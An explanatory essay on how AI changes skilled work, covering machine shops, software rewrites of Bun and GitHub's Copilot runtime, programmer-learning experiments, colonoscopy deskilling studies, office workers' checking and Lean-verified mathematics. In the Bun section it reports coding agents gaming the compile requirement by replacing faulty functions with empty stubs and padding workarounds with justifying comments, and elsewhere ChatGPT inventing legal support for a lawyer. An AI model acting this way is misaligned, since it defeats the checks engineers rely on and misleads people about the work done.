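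An employer could leave the checking with programmers or give it to operators, who earn about $8 an hour less. *From On-Control Programming to Collision-Free Machining* (Johann, 2026), written for the software supplier ModuleWorks, claims that bringing digital programming and collision checks to the shop floor can improve safety and productivity. With an AI system at the machine, operators could take over programming that offices have kept from them for decades, or they could just start programs they cannot judge. An operator like Mark at the carmaker, who had long relied on programmers for the threading feed, would have had trouble spotting a wrong feed in an AI's program.

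People usually learn to judge programs by writing simple ones and watching them fail. Hashem Pour and colleagues consider writing code by hand important for learning to run the machines, but simple programs are also the easiest for AI to take over. *Do Not Let AI Erase CNC Apprenticeships* (Tsipursky, 2026) urges shops to distinguish between automating beginners' tasks and eliminating beginners' jobs. AI could also help teach apprentices, since GPT-4o correctly explained the program for Šket's test block line by line. A shop could have apprentices write a program first, compare it with the AI's version, and then prove out both with a machinist supervising. This would take longer than letting the AI do the work, and the shop would pay for the extra hours years before it needed the apprentices' judgment.

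## Software engineers who supervise AI

Making software involves much the same steps as making the steel pin. Someone decides what the program should do, plans how to build it, writes the code, tests it and judges whether it is good enough to release. Until recently, software engineers wrote most of the code themselves. Many now leave the writing to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to edit files and run commands, responding to the results over many steps. The engineer still has to specify the task, split it into pieces that agents can finish, arrange the reviews and tests, and decide what to accept.

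Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 45 percent described doing familiar work faster, 37 percent described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12 percent described new kinds of work, mainly building and directing agents. Choudhuri asked only about gains, so the answers can't show what developers had lost. To give the AI standards to follow, developers also wrote down knowledge they had kept in their heads. Record-playback would have captured such knowledge from a machinist's movements, but these developers had to put it into words, as a part programmer does.

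### Two rewrites

Engineers used to think rewriting a large working program was a bad idea. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called it the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed this by making code much cheaper to write, and gives several examples.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in about a year, in the programming language Zig. Zig requires programmers to release memory when the program has finished with it, and Bun sometimes leaked memory or crashed because its programmers had forgotten to do this or had done it twice. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in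 11 days.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, similarly used Copilot to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in Rust. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led most of the work with support from a team. Toub (2026) wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
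| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| New Rust code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time taken | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Main engineer's own time | Most of the 11 days | About three weeks |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

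Sumner and Toub both work for companies that sell the AI they used (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025), so they had reason to present the results favorably. But Anthropic has run its own coding tool on the new Bun since June 2026, which it would be very unlikely to do if the new Bun did not work.

The estimates in the last row are weaker evidence, because they describe projects that nobody would have started. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* makes this point about such estimates generally, but its example suggests that Sumner did not exaggerate. About ten engineers at the software company Sentry took a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines, at a cost of perhaps $2 million to $4 million. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, that money pays for 7 to 13 years of one person's work, which works out to some 7,000 to 14,000 lines per person per year. Sumner's estimate assumes a much faster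 rate of nearly 180,000 lines per person per year.

### What the engineers contributed

Before the translation started, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common patterns from one language in the other. Claude turned the discussion into a guide and also compiled a table of when the program could safely release each piece of memory. Sumner read both documents and had AI reviewers look for contradictions. He tried the process on 3 files before running it on all 1,448.

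About two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing one another's work because they were all changing the same copy of the code. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid the commands that caused this. He later divided the agents among four copies, 16 to each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of this code worked yet.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents, read their output and looked for signs of trouble. When he found a fault, he usually changed the instructions that had led to it instead of correcting the code by hand. This was closer to planning a job in the programming office than to operating a lathe by hand, but Sumner also monitored the work in progress, as a machinist watches the cut.

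Bun's creator chose to translate everything at once because of his own experience. He had begun Bun by translating part of another program by hand, and had concluded that converting a program in stages means writing temporary code that someone must later remove. GitHub's team instead converted one component at a time, and Engineer's Codex reports that they put out 135 releases along the way. Both methods worked, so an engineer could not have looked up a rule for choosing between them.

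### Checking code that nobody could read in full

Sumner's rewrite added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in 11 days, he would have had to read 64 lines a minute without sleeping. Toub had colleagues to help, but to read 800,000 lines alone in three 40-hour weeks, he would have had to read 111 a minute. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub combined human review with automated tests and divided the work into 128 pull requests, which are sets of changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main program. The average pull request would still have contained over 6,000 lines.

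Sumner therefore relied on AI for most of the reviewing. For each piece of code, one agent translated it, two others reviewed the translation, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code left another part of the program to close a connection later but released the connection's memory immediately. The other part would then have used the released memory and released it again. The code looked plausible, and the compiler, which turns code into a form the computer can run, had accepted it.

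The compiler found about 16,000 errors once all the files existed. When Sumner told the agents to make everything compile, some of them replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. Operators at Lynn had inflated their tape time in much the same way. Sumner noticed that the agents were adding suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

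Bun's tests, which made more than a million checks, were written in TypeScript, so Sumner could run them on both the old program and the new one. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Before accepting the rewrite, Sumner himself confirmed that the tests were running, since a skipped test could look like a passed one.

The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Several came from lines that look almost the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. For example, one line in the old program added a file to a list and checked the result. To save time, the Rust version omitted such checks from the copy that users received, which also removed the step that added the file. The fault did not appear in the version that developers used for testing. An agent also left in a temporary value that limited Bun to 270,272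 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects reached the limit. A comment beside the value described it as a stand-in, so a person reading it would probably have questioned the value.

A rewrite is also easier to check than most software work. As Engineer's Codex points out, the old program serves as the specification, although agents tend to miss behavior that nobody wrote down. New software has no earlier version to compare it with, and people often find out what they want only by trying it. An engineer who supervises agents on a new product has to decide what the tests should check, and reviewers may all miss a mistake in that decision.

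### Learning with and without AI

Sumner could supervise the agents partly because he had written the original program. Someone whose first job is supervising agents may never get that experience. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on a small version of this problem with 52 programmers. All had used the programming language Python for more than a year and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for Python programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

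The participants had 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran, and the other was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and produce a complete solution on request. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as possible. Afterwards, all 52 took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, tested how well they could find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind Trio.

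The group with AI averaged about 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged about 65 percent. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 17 percent, but the gap was 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percent, or 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups followed a normal curve, about 77 percent of the people who worked without AI would have scored higher than the average AI user.

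AI saved little time. The group with AI took about 23 minutes on average and the group without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, so the real difference was probably somewhat larger.

The scores differed most on questions about finding faults. People without AI had run into more errors, typically three compared with one for those using AI, and had to work out the causes themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned, much as Tom, the apprentice at the carmaker, learned from trying to stop the chatter. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

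The way people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The researchers sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
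| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the writing to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more interested or better prepared. The groups are also so small that one unusual person could change an average a lot. The table suggests ways of working that an employer could test, but it does not show that they would help everyone.

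### Replies and related studies

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* (2026), a detailed critique, argues that the groups with and without AI worked under conditions too different to compare. The AI helped with minor Python syntax, as an ordinary code editor would have, while the other group apparently had no such help. In the last pilot study, people without AI struggled so much with syntax that only 60 percent finished, compared with 90 percent of those with AI. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints to the main experiment. The critique also objects to the time pressure, which it argues was worse for the group without AI.

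These are good reasons to distrust the speed comparison. They explain the quiz results less well, because poorer tools and more stress should have lowered the scores of the people without AI, who still did better. The critique's objection that there was no later test is stronger. A quiz a few minutes after the task measures what people have just learned, and the gap in scores might shrink or grow within a month.

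In one of the early pilots, about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, a quarter did, even after a stricter warning. A company that wants its trainees to practice without AI may have similar trouble.

Other studies have found a similar pattern, though none repeats the experiment exactly. InfoQ (2026) describes research at the University of Maribor, in Slovenia, on 32 students who spent ten weeks learning React, a library for building websites. Students who used AI more to write and debug code got lower grades, but using it for explanations had no clear link to grades. Weaker students may simply have needed more code from the AI.

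*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles instead of code. Participants solved puzzles without help, then with AI available on request, and then without it. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was removed.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The study looked in their practice records for a pattern that might show AI was replacing practice. Users who showed this pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly, except those on the rosters of two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. The study suggests that these contests, which forbid AI, select people who use it in addition to practice, but it cannot rule out that stronger programmers lose less by using AI.

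Practicing with AI can sometimes help people learn. Lira and colleagues (2025) gave people a short lesson in professional writing and then had them practice either with an AI tool or on their own. Those with the tool put in less effort but later wrote better cover letters without it. They may have learned from seeing good examples, which a programmer could also do by studying an AI's code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that AI often improves immediate performance while leaving people's unaided ability unchanged or lower, and that much depends on how they use it.

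That paper also points out that company records show how people use the skills they already have, but little about whether anyone is learning new ones. Likewise, the carmaker's production figures would not have shown that Mark did not know the formula for threading.

### Entry-level hiring

Beginners also need someone to hire them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. By July 2025, employment of software developers in that age group was nearly 20 percent below its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

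The economists suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge from books and courses than knowledge from experience, and new graduates have mostly the first kind. In Autor and Thompson's terms, AI would be removing the simpler programming tasks, which employers used to give to beginners.

There are other explanations for the decline. American interest rates rose quickly from March 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A tax change that took effect the same year made firms spread their deductions for software development over several years. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues accounted for this kind of shock by comparing workers within the same firm, and the decline remained when they left out technology companies. But their method removes only shocks that affect all of a firm's staff alike, and a firm short of money may stop recruiting graduates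 first, whether or not it uses AI.

Such a firm does not have to dismiss anyone. Suppose it employs 100 developers aged 22 to 25 and normally hires 25 a year to replace those who turn 26. If it hires only 18 a year, the group shrinks to 79 in three years. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that American firms that adopted AI reduced their junior staff mainly by hiring less. Other firms did not reduce their junior staff as much, which fits the AI explanation better than a general downturn. But early adopters may have differed from other firms in other ways too.

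*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on pay or working hours in 11 occupations in Denmark, including software development. The Danish records ended in 2024 and the American payroll figures in 2025, before agents could do anything like the Bun rewrite, so these studies don't show how the agents of 2026 are affecting entry-level jobs. They also don't show whether the decline in young developers came mainly from AI or from a slump at the same time.

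### Who chooses the experiments

A common answer to such worries is that AI will take over the routine work and people will keep the judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested part of this idea on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so that the test would measure the choice of experiments rather than coding skill. They compared Claude's work with the best attempt at each problem by any of 24 recruited experts.

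Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt. It would have needed about 43 hours of computer time to make the progress an expert made in 100. The standard is high because the best attempts on the eight problems could come from different experts. By this measure, AI efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI would have matched the best experts less than four months before Opus 5.5 reached its score.

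This is strong evidence against the idea that only people can decide what to try next. An experienced engineer makes a similar decision when choosing which test to run on a faulty program, as Bill did when he worked out why the bar was chattering. Adler expected automation to leave people with the harder functions, but we can no longer assume that choosing experiments will be one of them.

Some kinds of judgment are harder to test. Anthropic's TASTE, a separate benchmark despite the similar name, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. Human researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model in the original test, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing. But the ratings researchers gave before discussing them predicted other researchers' preferences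 only 53 percent of the time. People's lead over AI is easiest to see on this kind of question, although nobody has yet checked who was right. The benchmark measures agreement with experienced people, not whether the research would have turned out well, so a model that disagreed with them could sometimes have been right.

TasteVal has a clearer standard of success, but the researchers supplied both the standard and the problems. Efficient use of computer time is also a poor guide to whether a project is worth doing or what harm a wrong conclusion might cause. Sumner made decisions of this kind at the start of the Bun project, when he decided that Bun needed rewriting, and at the end, when he decided that passing the existing tests was enough to accept the new code but not yet enough to release it to all users.

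## Doctors and office workers who rely on AI

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study were learning something new, and some of them missed a chance to acquire a skill because they relied on AI. A doctor who has performed the same examination thousands of times already has the skill but could lose it without practice. People call both deskilling, and sometimes also use the word when a job stops requiring a skill.

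In the machine shops, Mark, at the carmaker, had never learned the formula for threading, while the English machinist whom Shaiken interviewed still had his skill but didn't need it in his new job. An employer can teach people a skill they never learned or schedule practice for those who are losing one, but neither is worth paying for if nobody needs the skill any more.

### Four clinics in Poland

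In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Removing them prevents some cancers. The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems mark suspected growths on the camera's picture as the doctor watches it on a screen. The endoscopist still has to bring the whole lining into view and decide what to remove.

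*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. In a trial at these centers, the AI came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

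The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell 6 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), so the true decline could be anything from slight to very serious. Doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per 100 examinations in both periods.

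### What else changed that winter

The confidence interval allows for chance, but not for other differences between the two periods. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study covers 1,382 examinations from the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 from the first. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

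The patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. This could have lowered the detection rate, because the endoscopists found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 percent of younger ones. But the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the rate by 6 points, and it clearly did not drop that far. Budzyń and his colleagues also adjusted for age and sex, and the decline remained. They could not adjust for missing information. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients, and nobody had recorded how long the endoscopist spent looking.

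The results from the days with AI make the decline harder to interpret. The detection rate on those days was 25.3 percent, also lower than before the AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 randomized trials, estimates that the system used in Poland multiplies the detection rate by 1.26. If nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 36 percent. A change in the patients would have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Deskilling could have too, if the doctors had become less careful even when the AI was on.

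The five women among the 19 endoscopists account for about two-thirds of the overall decline, though they did only about a quarter of the examinations. Their rate without AI fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. An unusually high rate over three months is often partly luck, and a lower one tends to follow. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility for the two centers that started with the highest rates.

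They also argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. That is reasonable, but it would be just as surprising for them to lose a skill that quickly because of AI. A change in attention seems more likely. The researchers themselves suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient whether the cause is inattention or lost skill, but a hospital would need a different remedy for each.

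A comparison with similar clinics that had no AI during the same winter would have helped, since the suspension of screening would have affected them too. Randomly assigning AI to some endoscopists and then testing all of them without it would be better still.

### Letters to the journal

In one of several letters about the study that the journal printed in December 2025, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the result might reflect "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who can rely on AI to spot growths may spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing the whole lining and judging what the growths are. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice without it.

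On this view, the job now needs less of one skill and more of others. That may be true, but the Polish study did not measure the other skills, and doctors still had to spot adenomas themselves in the patients they examined without AI.

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Israel, were more worried about trainees, who might never learn to search the lining systematically if they wait for the AI's markings. They also pointed out that the Polish detection rate left out serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that trials should examine both questions. They said their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that researchers still had to determine whether the effect was genuine. Some of the coverage was less cautious. Scientific American ran *Is AI ruining our skills* (2026) under the claim that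 reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers".

### Taking the AI away again

The most useful follow-up comes from Norway, and Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, a measure that, unlike adenoma detection, does not require a laboratory result.

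| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the result doesn't rule out a moderate fall, from 28 to about 23 percent. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

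The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had got used to having help rather than forgotten how to find adenomas.

A three-year Japanese study led by Taishi Okumura covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those who started with low rates did not change significantly. But three years of ordinary experience might have produced the improvement anyway.

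*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter from two British researchers, points out that doctors in the Japanese data found large adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, Okumura's team had not assigned patients to AI at random, so the group without it may have included more patients with cancer.

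### Detection while the AI is on

Randomized trials generally find that AI helps while it is running. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect that this figure overstates the gain, because doctors in the comparison groups may have used AI on other days and become worse without it.

A very large American study avoids most of this problem. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on veterans' hospitals that received AI devices by random selection, so doctors at the other hospitals had no AI there to get used to. The study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.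 Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at the hospitals with AI and fell slightly at the others. This is good evidence that AI can help in routine practice, but the reported rates do not show how well doctors with access to AI would do without it.

Very skilled doctors may gain less from AI. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* describes a randomized trial in which highly experienced endoscopists found no more adenomas with AI than without it. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, junior endoscopists benefited from AI, but most of the extra adenomas found were tiny. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomized trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancers or deaths.

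The trainees who gain most from AI are also the most likely to miss learning to work without it. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors' rate rose by nearly 8 points with AI, and there was no clear sign that they had learned less. But all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. None of these studies included doctors who had used AI from their first examination, so they do not test whether such doctors would acquire the skill at all.

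### Checking instead of producing

Office work has no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate, so researchers have mostly had to ask people about their own thinking. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 real tasks, such as writing an email, summarizing a document or finding a fault in code.

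For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated their confidence in the AI, in their ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to judge its output. They then said whether mental activities such as recalling facts, solving problems and judging quality had taken more or less effort than they would have without AI.

People reported thinking critically in 59 percent of the tasks. They were less likely to do so when they were more confident in the AI, and more likely when they were more confident in themselves. Each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds that they reported thinking critically, which would lower a 60 percent chance to about 43 percent.

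Most people said that AI had reduced their effort, though fewer said so about judging quality than about anything else. They described spending less time gathering information and solving problems, and more time verifying information and fitting the AI's answers into their work. Lee and colleagues call the resulting role "stewardship", because the person guides the AI and remains responsible for the result. One lawyer, for example, had to manually check the laws that ChatGPT found, because it tended to invent support for whatever point he was making.

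Others left the checking to someone else or skipped it. A marketing writer said that another part of the team verified and rewrote the text. A sales representative with a daily quota said there was little time to think about the results. As in the machine shop, whether people checked the machine's output depended partly on how their employer had organized the job. Some people also lacked the knowledge to check, and 58 of the 319 mentioned difficulty inspecting the AI's answers.

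These answers do not show that AI made anyone worse at thinking. Lee and colleagues asked each person only once, so they could not tell whether anyone's ability had changed, and they did not check whether the work was right. Someone who trusts AI to correct spelling may be wise not to think hard about it. People may also give AI their easiest tasks, which would explain both the high confidence and the lack of critical thinking without one causing the other.

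Lee and colleagues acknowledge that survey participants sometimes confused less effort in general with less effort in thinking critically. Participants also could not report errors they had failed to notice. Martin and Beach learned more about machinists' knowledge by giving them problems to solve. Researchers could test office workers in a similar way by planting errors in an AI's output, counting how many people find them, and repeating the test a year later. The survey measures how people think they use their skills, and it offers some evidence that their jobs now need more checking and less drafting.

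### Gaining, keeping and losing skill

In *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*, Oviedo-Trespalacios, Laksanadjaja and Torkamaan (2026), of Delft University of Technology, interviewed 38 professionals in the Netherlands and asked them directly about skill. The interviewees included consultants, lecturers, engineers and lawyers, and almost two-thirds had five years' experience or less.

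About 80 percent expected that AI could harm professional skills over time, mainly because people would hand over tasks and stop practicing them. But few thought they depended on it too much themselves. About 70 percent described situations in which AI had left their skills much as they were. Some of them used it rarely or checked everything it produced. Others said they had learned from it, for instance by picking up words from its writing or using the time it saved for harder work.

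The Delft researchers classed some people as maintaining their skills even though they were missing chances to learn. One had used AI to draft a text in an unfamiliar style, and said that their skills had not decreased but that they "also didn't learn anything new". Another now got only two comments from colleagues on a piece of work, and learned less as a result. Neither an experienced consultant nor a new one would notice a decline if their writing stayed the same, but the new one may never acquire the skill that the experienced one has kept.

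About half of the participants thought that AI had changed which skills mattered. One expected to need good prompts more than detailed knowledge of a programming language. Another did not mind some skills deteriorating, just as they did not mind their handwriting getting worse. These judgments about what a job needs can be wrong. Several participants pointed out that AI cannot help someone who has to answer a question in a meeting.

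The interviews describe skills that people think they have lost, never learned or stopped needing, but do not measure those skills. An older case that did not involve AI is better evidence that trained people can forget their work. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks that they had not needed to do by hand in all that time.

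## Mathematicians and proofs checked by computer

Endoscopists can still look for adenomas without AI, even if some now do it less well. But in 2026 AI proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof's code is 17.4 million lines long, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Mathematicians can trust such a proof without reading it because the code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

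### What a proof checker does

An ordinary proof has to convince expert readers, who can miss mistakes or run out of patience. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who announced in 2013 that he had proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, as in 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. The first version had problems, and the corrected version ran to more than 500 pages. A computer check did not confirm it until November 2026.

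Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to rewrite it in steps so small that following them takes no expertise. Mathematicians call this formalizing the proof, and until recently it was slow, tedious work. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* includes a very small example. Let p and q be any two statements. The theorem is `p ∧ q → q ∧ p`, which means that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The proof is one line:

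`fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩`

Here hp is a proof of p and hq is a proof of q. The line takes the two proofs and returns them in the opposite order. Lean checks that the first now proves q and the second proves p, as the theorem requires. If the author had forgotten to swap them, Lean would have found a proof of p where it needed a proof of q and rejected the line.

Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that a small central program called the kernel checks proofs from any source, so people need to trust only the kernel. But in 2026 Lean's developers published an account of a fault that affected the kernel's soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. Leo de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, pointed out in a talk, also titled *Lean*, that other programs can check the same proofs independently. A false proof would then have to get past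 all of them.

### The gauge and the drawing

Machine shops have a simpler tool that does a similar job. An inspector can check a hole with a gauge, a rod whose ends match the smallest and largest diameters the drawing allows. The hole passes if the small end goes in and the large end does not. The inspector does not need to know how the machinist made the hole, and may not be able to make one. But the gauge only tests the part against the drawing. Suppose the drawing of the steel pin asks for 16 threads to the inch, while the bolt that has to screw into it has 20. A pin that matches the drawing will pass inspection, but it will be useless because the bolt won't fit.

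In Lean, the formal statement of the theorem corresponds to the drawing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows how easily that statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A formal version that allows all "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this version as properly written, but nobody will be able to prove it, so the mistake should come to light.

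A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only n = 4, it would be true and much easier to prove, and Fermat proved that case in the 17th century. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who compared the statement with the intended theorem would notice that almost all of it was missing. A person supervising an AI's proof therefore needs less knowledge than an operator at a prove-out in one respect, because they do not have to follow how the AI did the work, but they must understand exactly what it was supposed to prove.

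The startup Axiom Math recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. To be sure what the formal theorem says, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions scattered through more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

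Xena considers the successful proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a definition that let extra groups onto the list would only make the theorem easier to prove.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes the company's warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

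OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used. None of the three had come with Lean code, so no proof checker had verified the faulty argument. Lean would have rejected the faulty step in a complete formal proof.

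By Xena's count, about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, leaving roughly 400 without any. Quanta Magazine put the share with formal proofs at about a third. The three withdrawals are less than 1 percent of the manuscripts without code, but they reflect only errors found within a day, so they provide little evidence of how many errors remain.

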